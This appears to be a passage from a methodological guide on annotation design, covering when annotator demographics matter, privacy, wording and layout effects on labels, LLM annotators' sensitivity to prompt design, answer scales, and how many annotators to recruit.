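It is surprising that no characteristic survived in POPQUORN, because *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), which introduced the dataset, found that the same ratings differed significantly by race and age. For that study, 262 people in the United States gave 13,036 ratings to 1,500 Reddit comments.

Their model had an intercept for each comment but none for each annotator. It therefore treated the roughly 50 ratings from one person as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. Maurer and colleagues reran the analysis both ways, using conventional regression instead of their own stricter method. The table shows differences in points on the five-point scale, with standard errors in brackets:

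| Comparison | Comment intercepts only | Comment and annotator intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | +0.18 (0.04) | +0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic or Latino and Asian annotators | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
| White and Asian annotators | −0.11 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.13) |
| Annotators aged 60–64 and over 65 | +0.20 (0.05) | +0.19 (0.18) |

The estimated differences barely changed, but the standard errors grew about three and a half times, and none of the group differences remained significant.

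A standard formula shows why the change is so large. If each person gives *m* ratings, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ after accounting for the comments, ignoring this correlation makes the standard error of a group difference too small by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). With 50 ratings each, a factor of 3.6 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.24, so a moderate tendency for people to be consistently strict or lenient is enough to produce the change. For comparing groups, the 13,036 ratings give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

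The corrected analysis can't tell us whether the groups rate alike, because the study had too few people. For Black and Asian annotators, the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from about −0.1 to +0.5 points.

### Large effects and small shares of variance

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, studied English and Spanish tweets that annotators had labelled as sexist or not. They attribute 92% of the variance to the tweets and at most 8% to demographics. Yet they estimate that the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white annotators.

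The 92% figure needs correcting because it combines the variance from tweets, annotators and language. The model gives a variance of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language. In this kind of model for yes-or-no answers, the residual variance is fixed at about 3.29, which brings the total to 42.85. Tweets account for 79% of that total and annotators for 13%. The 8% that remains after all three sources is the fixed residual variance. It doesn't measure the effects of demographics, which the model estimates separately.

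Differences between tweets still explain far more of the variance in labels than anything else, which is compatible with a large odds ratio. Suppose a white annotator has a 50% probability of calling a borderline tweet sexist. If the odds are 5.5 times as high for an otherwise similar Black annotator, that annotator's probability is 85%. For a tweet that is almost certainly harmless, the probability rises only from 1% to 5%, and for a blatantly sexist one, from 99% to 99.8%. Most of the variance comes from the difference between harmless and blatant tweets, on which nearly everyone agrees. The size of the group also matters. If one annotator in ten were Black, the difference between Black and white annotators would contribute less than 1% of the total variance, even if it mattered a lot on borderline tweets.

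The odds ratio for Black annotators is also easy to misread. Mohammadi and colleagues estimate that living in Africa rather than Europe multiplies the odds of calling a tweet sexist by 0.06. For a Black annotator in Africa, the two effects combine to give an odds ratio of about 0.3, so this person would be less likely than a white European to call a tweet sexist. "Black" on a form may describe people with very different backgrounds, and the estimated effect depends on which other variables the model includes.

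### Can a profile predict a label?

If demographics shape labels, they should help a model predict how a given person will label a text. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

In a 2023 experiment, Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. They started with a model that had a separate output for each annotator, then added a component for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. As a control, they shuffled the annotators among the groups at random. The real groups worked no better than the shuffled ones. For women, F1 was 0.62 without groups, with real groups and with shuffled groups. But the model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, which may have left little for group membership to add, and the experiment tested only one characteristic at a time.

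In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict annotators' labels using profiles of their age, gender, race and education. The five datasets contained 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators in the United States. The profiles improved predictions on new texts when the annotators had appeared in the training data, though an ID number for each annotator improved them much more. The profiles barely helped with new annotators.

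The gains came mainly from annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique. The model seems to have used the profile to identify individual annotators. If only one annotator was a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identified her, and the model had already seen how she labels. If the model had learned how people with those characteristics label in general, the profile should also have helped with new annotators and with those who share a common profile.

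Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, came to the opposite conclusion, partly with the same toxicity data as the 2023 experiment. They argue that about 20 labels per person are too few to train a separate output for each annotator, and that single characteristics are too coarse. Their model combines all the available characteristics and learns which profiles tend to go with similar labels. It reached an F1 of 0.725 for hate speech and 0.645 for toxicity, compared with 0.415 and 0.486 for a text-only model.

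Those gaps overstate what the profiles contribute. The text-only model learned from majority labels and the others from individual labels, so the profile wasn't the only difference. With RoBERTa, another standard way of encoding the text, the gaps shrank, with scores of 0.702 against 0.710 for hate speech and 0.613 against 0.645 for toxicity. Zhang and Çöltekin also divided the data by text and not by annotator. All but one of the annotators in the hate speech test had appeared in training, as had about two thirds of those in the toxicity test. The models could again have used the profiles to identify individual annotators, and the paper has no test on new annotators that would rule this out.

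The 2025 result is more relevant to planning because the team hasn't recruited its annotators yet. The team can't count on a profile of these four characteristics to predict how a new person will label, at least in the United States.

Groups may still divide over particular comments. For comments whose ratings formed separate camps, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tested whether real groups explained the camps better than random groups of the same size. Across four datasets, race and gender often did. But the direction varied, with the score for African American annotators negative in one dataset and positive in two others. Where comments had only about five annotators each, some stayed divided however the researchers grouped the annotators, so recording more characteristics would not have explained the split.

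### A rule for selecting questions

The team should record a characteristic only if it can write down its reason for doing so and what it will do with the answers. The reason should name the items or labels the characteristic is likely to affect, or the groups whose participation the team needs to show.

Showing which groups took part in the labelling is a good reason to record a characteristic, even if it doesn't predict how people label. A company that removes comments about women should be able to show that women helped decide which ones to remove, whether or not their labels differ from men's. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting crowdsourced datasets, suggests asking which communities the resulting models will affect most, and which could suffer most if none of their members take part.

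Annotators' attitudes and experience are often closer to the cause of their labels than demographics are. When Fleisig and colleagues trained models to predict individual offensiveness ratings, the most useful single predictor was whether the annotator thought toxic posts were a problem, narrowly ahead of race. Those two answers and the annotator's social media use together predicted ratings as well as the full set of demographic questions, with the same average error of 0.79 points. Concern for care was the only characteristic independently associated with ratings in both halves of D3CODE. Attitude questions shouldn't resemble the label too closely, though, because the answer to "Are you easily offended?" would predict offensiveness ratings without explaining them.

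It also helps to ask annotators directly about the characteristic that matters. If the team wants people who understand a dialect, it should ask which dialects they read easily, because race or birthplace would be a poor substitute.

For the earlier example of labelling comments as sexist for a moderation tool, the team's list might look like this:

| Possible question | Reason for this task | Decision |
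|---|---|---|
| Which dialects do you read easily? | Outsiders may miss an insult or see one that isn't there. | Ask before recruiting |
| Gender | The comments are about women, who should have a say in the labels. | Ask |
| How important is religion to you? | Comments on modest dress may divide religious and non-religious annotators. | Ask |
| Have you had sexist abuse online? | People who have may recognise veiled threats. | Ask for a yes or no, and make it optional |
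| Age | Older annotators may react more strongly to hateful words. | Ask in three broad bands |
| Education, income | None | Leave out |
| Sexual orientation | None, unless the comments also target gay people | Leave out |

A team that only wants to know whether its annotators form groups that label differently may not need to record their characteristics. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group annotators by how often they agree on the items they share, identifying them only by anonymous ID numbers. In a Nigerian Pidgin sentiment dataset, this sorted 11 annotators into three clusters. But the method works only after labelling, and only if annotators share enough items. It also can't show that a community is missing from the annotator pool.

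### Privacy

The profiles that let a model tell annotators apart can also let people identify them. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator. The analysis by Pei and Jurgens used ten age bands, four racial groups, three genders and three levels of education, which make 360 possible combinations, more than the 262 people who took part.

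Removing names is not enough to keep annotators anonymous. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how AI agents re-identified participants in a set of interviews that Anthropic had redacted and published, a task that once took a lot of manual work and expertise. Interviews contain far more clues than a few checkbox answers, so the result applies most directly to projects that publish annotators' written explanations or life stories.

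Broad categories make annotators harder to identify but lose detail. Mohammadi and colleagues merged 45 countries into five regions, which cut the number of different profiles from 266 to 117. But merging hides differences within a region, such as the unusually low offensiveness ratings from China. A team can instead keep the detailed answers in a separate, restricted file and publish only broad bands, leaving out any profile that fits just one or two people.

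Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a persecuted group may be unable to identify themselves safely. Participants in a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (2026) said that queer annotators in hostile regions can't explain why the material distresses them without risking their safety. Every sensitive question needs a "prefer not to answer" option that doesn't affect pay or access to work. Letting people decline needn't ruin the data. Pei and Jurgens asked their questions after the task, explained why they were asking and let people decline, and over 95% of participants filled in the questionnaire.

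### The burden on minorities

A team that knows which annotators belong to a targeted group could harm them by sending them all the abuse of that group. Muhumuza and colleagues want these annotators to have a say in where offence ends and hatred begins, but warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats does psychological harm, especially when the pay is poor. They argue for including people on their own terms, without shifting the work of moderation onto the people the content hurts most. In practice, the team can let annotators choose how much of this material they see.

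Questions about personal experience can be painful to answer. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), annotators talked about their lived experience before judging possibly hateful posts. Several disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. The researchers limited the length of the conversation, ended it with a gentler exchange, and did not press people who gave brief answers on sensitive subjects. They treat the emotional effort as a burden on workers that a team should budget for.

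Such conversations can also change the labels. The researchers warn that someone could use them to steer annotators towards a desired result. A team that only wants to record experience should ask about it briefly, preferably after the labelling.

### Categories that don't travel

A form written for one country may not work in another. Pei and Jurgens used categories based on the US Census, which suited a sample meant to represent the United States. Such divisions may mean little elsewhere, as the Latin American workers who had to sort faces by race found.

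Some characteristics are easier to compare than others. Maurer and colleagues could convert different countries' school and university qualifications to an international scale of education levels. Race was harder to compare, even within their datasets. Some annotators had ticked several boxes, so the researchers kept the five most common pairs and put all other combinations into one "multiracial" group to keep the number of categories manageable. They also dropped about 2% of the annotators in the hate speech data because they had chosen more than one religion or sexuality. An annotator with a less common background was therefore more likely to end up in a catch-all category or be left out of the analysis.

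A project in several countries can use shared questions for things that have a similar meaning everywhere, such as age or years of schooling, and let local reviewers write the other questions. These may ask about caste in India or the languages a person speaks at home in Nigeria. The team should store each answer as the annotator gave it and merge categories only in a copy, so that anyone who disagrees with the merging can go back to the original answers.

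## Wording, order, answer scales and context

The same annotator can label a comment differently if the team asks about it differently. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from opinion polling, in which people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Questions of opinion are more sensitive to such changes than questions of fact, so design matters most in the tasks on which annotators disagree most.

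### Wording and stated purpose

Suppose a block of flats bans large dogs, and a team wants to automate the rule. The team could ask annotators whether the dog in each photograph is large and let software apply the ban, or it could show annotators the rule and ask whether the dog breaks it. The two questions produce different results, even though the rule depends only on size.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches using four invented rules about dogs in flats, office clothing, school meals and online comments. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule, and 20 Mechanical Turk workers answered each version of the question about every item. One group did not see the rule and marked which features were present,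 and the researchers then applied the rule to their answers. The other group saw the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their judgement.

Workers who saw the rule found fewer violations than workers who did not. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different answers about 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals whose features were already in dispute, the figure was 63.3%.

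Balagopalan and colleagues tested several simple explanations for the gap. They told a third group what the features were for, asking them to consider, for instance, whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space. The gap remained, and for meals and dogs the extra information made no significant difference to the answers. On a sample of the items, it also didn't matter whether workers judged the rule before or after marking the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it. The researchers suggest that workers gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, can hurt somebody. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it.

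As a result, models trained on the feature labels also predicted too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as when the researchers added 20% to 40% noise to the training labels or discarded 50% to 95% of the data.

A team should ask annotators the question its system must answer. For a tool that sends sexist comments to moderators, "Does this comment contain a stereotype about women?" would probably produce more positive labels than "Does this comment break our rule against stereotypes about women?" The first question would suit a researcher counting stereotypes, but the second is closer to what the tool does.

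Annotators who aren't told a question's purpose will guess at one, so leaving it out doesn't make the question neutral. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and received 148 usable replies. Asked what would have helped with confusing questions, 69.1% chose the purpose of the question, 50.0% more context and 34.9% the platform that would use the labels. One worker complained that clients' examples are often "super basic, obvious".

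The survey shows what workers want but not whether providing it improves their labels. The experiment with rules suggests that stating a purpose will also change some labels. Still, if two annotators imagine different uses for their work, they may set different thresholds without anyone noticing. Fleisig and colleagues say such unstated assumptions may be an overlooked source of disagreement. Giving every annotator the same sentence about the purpose would remove some of the guesswork.

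### Order and screen layout

Kern and colleagues tested whether the layout of a labelling task affects the labels when the definitions stay the same. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Everyone read a tutorial with definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, judging whether each contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Three annotators labelled each tweet in each layout.

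| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

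The single screen produced the lowest rate for both labels. An annotator who has ticked one box may move on without considering the other, whereas separate screens make them answer both questions. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

Order also mattered in some cases. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, each label was less common if it came in the second round. Offensive language fell from 59.0% to 54.4%, perhaps because people were tired by then. When the two questions alternated, hate speech was slightly less common if it came second, and the rate of offensive language hardly changed. Kern and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), in which order had a larger effect. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech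 when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

Annotators using different layouts can flag different tweets even when their overall rates are similar. Kern and colleagues took the most common label for each tweet in each layout and compared these labels across layouts. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. But different people worked on each layout, so some of this disagreement would have appeared even with identical layouts. We can't tell how much, because no two groups used the same layout. The differences in overall rates are firmer evidence of a layout effect, since each rate comes from about 9,000 labels by about 180 people.

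The researchers then trained BERT, a standard language model for classifying text, on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, with test labels from all five layouts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it.

For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels scored 0.772, and the other four scored between 0.792 and 0.802. For hate speech, scores ranged from 0.681 to 0.704. These differences are small, but the models also classified different tweets as offensive. Predictions from the four models trained on separate questions agreed closely with each other (alphas of 0.86 to 0.90) and less with those from the single-screen model (0.68 to 0.75). For hate speech, the model trained on layout E needed more data than the others to perform acceptably. Models did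 no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts.

### The same choices with LLM annotators

A team that replaces some of its annotators with language models has to make similar choices, and the effects may be different. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets. They varied three things:

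- **Structure:** the model gave both labels in one reply, with either one first, or gave them in response to separate requests.
- **Batching:** each request contained one tweet or six.
- **Confidence:** the model gave only labels, or also stated how confident it was in each one.

This made 12 designs (3 × 2 × 2), all with the same definitions, and the researchers ran each one three times with each model.

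When the design stayed the same, the models mostly gave the same labels from one run to the next, with a median kappa of 0.91. When the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. A team that tests an LLM annotator only by rerunning it with the same design would therefore overestimate how stable its labels are. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across models and designs. Much of that range came from the choice of model, since the average was 18.6% for GPT-5.4 and 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

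Putting six tweets in one request lowered the rate of offensive language labels by 5.9 percentage points on average. But it raised the rate of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four, so no general correction would work for every model.

To compare the models with people, Reiter and colleagues excluded the designs that asked for confidence, because Kern and colleagues had not asked their annotators for it. They then calculated the standard deviation of the rates across designs. For offensive language, it was 4.6 percentage points for models and 3.3 for people. For hate speech, it was 5.1 points for models and 2.7 for people. However, the designs weren't equivalent, because half of the model designs in this comparison used batches of six tweets and none of the human layouts did. Batching had the largest average effect on offensive language.

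Asking for hate speech and offensive language labels together lowered the rate at which people labelled text offensive by 6.0 points but raised the rate for models. The increase was 2.7 points when models labelled offensive language first and 1.1 points when they labelled hate speech first.

A trial with people therefore can't show how a model will respond to a layout. Reiter and colleagues recommend trying at least two reasonable designs on the same items with every model under consideration. To estimate how common something is, they recommend testing more designs and reporting the range of results. The study did not include Claude or Gemini models, and it kept the wording constant, so the full range across models and prompts could be wider.

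### Answer scales

A yes/no question can hide a difference of opinion that a finer scale would reveal. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older annotators rate a comment from 1 ("not at all offensive") to 5 ("extremely offensive"):

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger annotators | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Older annotators | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 3.5 |

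If everyone who chose 3 or more answered yes to "Is this comment offensive?", 70 people in each group would say yes, and the groups would look the same. But the ratings show that 40 of the older annotators and none of the younger ones find the comment extremely offensive, and that the older annotators disagree more with each other.

The finer scale makes annotators less consistent. Suppose all 200 people rate the comment again a month later, and 30% of those who chose each rating move by one point, with people in the middle of the scale equally likely to move up or down. Only 70% of the annotators would repeat their exact rating. A yes/no answer would change only for people who cross the line between 2 and 3. Of the 30 people who first chose 2, 15% would move up, and of the 60 who chose 3, 15% would move down. That is 13.5 people on average, so about 93% of the annotators would repeat their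 yes or no.

Real annotators behave similarly, as the relabelled camera images showed. Xu and Jurgens report that finer ratings vary more between annotators than yes/no labels do. A drop in raw agreement after a change to a finer scale therefore does not prove that annotators have become careless. Alpha is a fairer measure here because it can allow for near misses.

A team can convert ratings to yes/no labels later but can't recover ratings from yes/no answers, which is a good reason to collect ratings. However, the team then has to choose a cut-off, and annotators who answered the yes/no question directly might have drawn the line elsewhere. People also tend to prefer the middle of a scale, so a 3 on a five-point scale may mean "somewhat offensive" or "I'd rather not commit". If the finished system has to give a yes or no, it is safer to ask annotators for both the decision and the rating.

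Every annotator should then answer both questions. Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which people gave false answers to shorten a questionnaire. If only a "yes" leads to a request for a rating, some annotators will learn that "no" is quicker.

### "Unsure" options and written reasons

Using the midpoint of a scale to record doubt makes answers hard to interpret. In *Activating the Annotator*, annotators judged posts on a five-point scale: "not harmful", "likely not harmful", "ambiguous", "likely harmful" and "clearly harmful". The researchers converted these answers to numbers from 1 to 5 to calculate averages. But the options describe how sure an annotator is that a post is harmful, not how much harm it does, so someone who is certain that a post does slight harm has no obvious answer. An annotator who chooses "ambiguous" may see two conflicting meanings, or may not know enough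 to judge.

A separate "unsure" button keeps doubt out of the ratings. It is more useful if annotators can also say why they are unsure:

- **"I don't understand the text."** The team may need a translation or a different annotator.
- **"I need to know more."** The team can look for the missing context.
- **"I understand it, but it could go either way."** The team may want to keep this answer as information about the item.

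Without an "unsure" button, annotators who can't choose a label have to guess, and nobody can tell their guesses from their opinions. But a tired annotator may press the button to finish faster, so using it shouldn't take less work than giving a label. The team should also decide in advance how to count "unsure" answers, because discarding them may lose the most disputed items.

Written reasons provide more information than labels alone. *Activating the Annotator* required at least 50 words about each of ten posts, which let the researchers see whether people based their judgements on the wording of a post or on their own experience. Fifty words per item would be far too much for a project with thousands of items, but a team could ask for one sentence on a random sample. The sample should not depend on the annotator's answer, because asking for reasons only after a particular label would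 discourage people from choosing that label.

An LLM annotator's confidence score can't replace an "unsure" button, and a team can't rely on low scores to find the items that people would dispute. In the study by Reiter and colleagues, asking for the score raised the rate of offensive-language labels by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the rate of hate-speech labels by 1.0. The scores also matched the models' agreement with themselves better than their agreement with people. The average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement was 5 to 6 points for the same model's labels under another design, but 16 points for hate speech and 22 for offensive language for an individual human annotator's labels.

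### Context given to annotators

Half of the workers Huang and colleagues surveyed wanted more context for confusing questions, but the effect of context depends on what the team supplies. Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them less likely to call it offensive, while showing photographs instead of captions settled some questions and raised others. Even providing no context affects the labels, because an annotator who sees only the comment will imagine a speaker and a situation.

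The finished system's purpose can guide how much context to show annotators. If moderators will see the whole conversation before they act, annotators should see it too. If a filter will receive only a single comment, labels based on the conversation may depend on information the filter lacks. A team that isn't sure can ask for one label before showing the context and another after, though the first answer may influence the second.

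Annotators' labels also depend on what they have in mind when they start. *Activating the Annotator* tested this with 104 people in the United States and Canada. Each person labelled ten posts about immigration, religion or gender that looked like ordinary opinions but that someone from the group being discussed might read as hostile. Before labelling, 60 participants read about a related situation and talked with a chatbot about their own experience. The chatbot then wrote a short summary for them to consult as they worked. The other 44 started labelling without this preparation.

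The average harm rating was 3.12 with the conversation and 2.78 without it. Participants who had the conversation chose "clearly harmful" for 17.3% of posts, compared with 9.5% for the others. They also disagreed more. Entropy measures the spread of labels, and is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and 2.32 bits when people divide equally among five options. Average entropy was 2.05 bits with the conversation and 1.88 without it, and alpha was 0.07 with it and 0.11 without it.

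Participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to notice harm. The researchers treat the wider spread of labels as evidence against this, because a hint should have pushed everyone towards the same answer. But some people may take a hint more readily than others, which would also increase the spread. The researchers deliberately chose posts that would divide people by background, so the effect would probably be smaller for ordinary posts. A team that wants personal perspectives could try a similar conversation with some of its annotators, but this would be a bad idea for prescriptive annotation.

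### Ratings and choices in preference data

Preference data can consist of ratings for single replies or choices between two replies. Xu and Jurgens, citing Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), say that these formats capture related but distinct judgements. An annotator may rate two replies 4 out of 5 and still prefer one, which the ratings would miss. An annotator who chooses the better of two terrible replies hasn't said that it is any good. A team that needs to know whether replies are acceptable should ask for ratings, even if it also asks for choices.

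In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how rating format affects the models trained on the ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each judge five chatbot replies to prompts related to gender. Participants rated each reply for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings.

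About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. Even a one-point difference counted as disagreement, so a yes/no question would probably have produced a lower figure.

The researchers then trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to favour replies with better ratings. They prepared the toxicity ratings in several ways and had GPT-4o-mini score the trained models' replies from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows the average change in score from before this training.

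| Preparation of the toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

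Ali and colleagues conclude that the five-point scale was 22% more effective than the two-point scale, and that keeping every rating was 53% more effective than majority vote. Both comparisons need some caution. All participants used the five-point scale, and the researchers made the shorter scales by merging ratings afterwards. The result therefore shows what is lost by discarding detail, but not how people would have answered on a two-point scale.

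Majority vote was also at a disadvantage because three people with five options may each choose a different rating, and the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why it did little better than using one person's rating. Averaging also leaves a single rating for each reply, and it did nearly as well as keeping them all. The results are therefore good evidence for using everyone's ratings, but weaker evidence for keeping them separate. Unanimous ratings may have done poorly because there was too little data, since only about 15% of replies qualified.

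The choice of annotators had effects of a similar size. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, compared with a gap of 0.044 between the five-point and two-point scales. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. In the original ratings, conservatives and Black participants had been more likely to find replies emotionally aware.

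None of this shows that the better-scoring models represent more people's views. GPT-4o-mini scored all the replies by a single standard, which the researchers checked against two people's judgements of 50 replies.

### What to fix, randomise and record

A team should fix the choices that determine what a label means and randomise those that would otherwise favour some items or answers by accident:

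| Choice | What to do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, definitions and purpose | Fix | The exact text, and the date of any change |
| Answer scale and "unsure" options | Fix | Every option, and how the team will count it |
| Context | Fix a rule for what to show | What the annotator saw with each item |
| Screen layout | Fix, or randomly assign annotators to two layouts | A screenshot, and the layout used for each label |
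| Order of items | Randomise for each annotator, but keep conversations in sequence | The position of each item |
| Order of questions | Fix if one answer depends on another; otherwise randomise between annotators | The order each annotator saw |
| Position of two replies | Randomise for each pair | Which reply came first |
| LLM annotator | Compare designs beforehand, then fix one | Model version, prompt, batch size, settings and date |

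Randomising the order of items spreads an order effect across them but doesn't remove it from individual labels. If tired annotators miss offensive language, a random order stops the same comments from always coming last. If the team also records each item's position, it can check whether labels change during a session.

When a team compares groups of annotators, each group needs the same design or the same mix of designs. If most Kenyan annotators see one screen and most Indian annotators see two, the effect of the layout could be mistaken for a cultural difference. Even a shared design may affect the groups differently, so a striking result is worth checking with a second layout.

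## Recruiting enough annotators of the right kinds

A difference between two groups can appear in the labels only if both groups take part in the labelling. Suppose that speakers of a dialect make up 10% of the annotator pool, and that they find certain comments harmless while everyone else finds them offensive. If the team assigns three annotators to each comment at random, the chance that none of them speaks the dialect is

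0.9³ = 0.729

On 72.9% of the comments, then, the dialect speakers' reading can't appear at all. On another 24.3%, one dialect speaker takes part and is outvoted. The chance that at least two of the three speak the dialect is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Majority labels would reflect the dialect speakers' reading on only 2.8% of these comments, even if those speakers all agreed with each other and never made a mistake.

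With 29 randomly chosen annotators per comment, there is a 95% chance that at least one speaks the dialect, but almost no chance that dialect speakers form a majority. Adding more random annotators is therefore not enough, and the team also has to decide whom to recruit and who labels which items.

### Three ways to recruit

A representative sample has the same mix of people as the population whose views the team wants to know. It suits questions such as what share of Kenyan adults would find a comment offensive. Crowdsourcing sites rarely supply such a sample. According to research cited in *CrowdWorkSheets*, more than 60% of crowdworkers in the United States are women, while in most other countries the majority are men. In the Global South, educated young men of high social standing are overrepresented. Quotas can correct the balance of men and women, but the women on a crowdsourcing site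 may still differ from other women. Maurer and colleagues say that research groups with little funding may be unable to afford the many annotators per item that a representative sample requires.

To compare groups, a team can recruit the same number of people from each, whatever their share of the population. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) used this form of stratification in *Whose View of Safety?* to study how harmful people find AI-generated images. Their main results come from 637 people in 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age band and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of the 1,000 images, so 20 people from one group could rate the full set once.

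Each image received about 32 ratings, roughly one per group. The data can therefore show how groups differ across many images, but not how a group such as young Black women sees one particular image. When raters scored how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a white rater was 0.57, and the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55.

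Recruiting equal numbers of annotators from groups of different sizes distorts overall percentages unless the team reweights the results by each group's share of the population. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and 55% of its members call a comment offensive, compared with 40% of everyone else. The correct overall figure is 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 40% = 41.5%, but a plain average of two equal groups would give 47.5%.

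The team also needs a rule for people who belong to more than one group. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) describes an experiment with separate annotator pools, including one for African Americans and one for LGBTQ people. The researchers placed each person in only one pool and asked the recruiting company to limit the overlap. For example, African Americans could make up at most 20.1% of the LGBTQ pool, 1.5 times their share of the population. Without a limit, a difference attributed to one identity might come partly from another.

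The third approach is to assign items to people with relevant knowledge, which suits labels that depend on a meaning outsiders would miss. The Chicago tweets needed annotators who could read the hand signs, and a representative sample of Americans would have contained almost none. A few such people per item may be enough, because the aim isn't to measure how common a view is. But experts can read too much into a text. *CrowdWorkSheets* cites a study in which medical experts were more likely than other annotators to wrongly mark a text as stating a medical relation, because they already knew the relation was true.

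### How many people

If half of a population would call a comment offensive, the share who would do so in a random sample of *n* people has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*). That is 0.29 with three annotators and 0.09 with thirty. Even with thirty, the sample share could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

Majority votes are also unreliable on contested comments. If 40% of the population disagrees with the rest, a panel of three will produce the minority's label 35% of the time, and a panel of fifteen will do so 21% of the time. If only 20% disagree, the chance of this error falls from 10% with three annotators, as calculated earlier, to 0.4% with fifteen. *Minority Reports* (2025) gives mathematical bounds on this error, which falls exponentially as panels grow, but more slowly the closer opinion is to an even split.

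Comparing two groups on a single comment takes far more people. Suppose 40% of one group and 55% of the other would call it offensive. A team that wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, needs this many people in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

The team needs 340 people in total if it recruits equal groups, or about 950 if it recruits a representative sample and the smaller group is 10% of the population.

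Few projects can afford either for every comment, so teams usually compare groups across many comments. This takes fewer people, but the team has to allow for the correlation between one person's labels, as the POPQUORN results showed. The earlier formula for standard errors applies here without its square root, so the team multiplies the number of labels by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If each annotator labels 20 items (*m*) and the correlation is 0.1 (ρ), the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs about 493 labels instead of 170, so it needs 25 annotators.

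| Items per person | People per group, if ρ = 0.1 | People per group, if ρ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 20 | 25 | 48 |
| 50 | 21 | 44 |
| 200 | 18 | 42 |

The right-hand column uses the correlation estimated earlier for POPQUORN. Giving each person more items soon stops reducing the number of people needed per group, because that number can't fall below 170 × ρ, which is 17 and 41 in these two cases.

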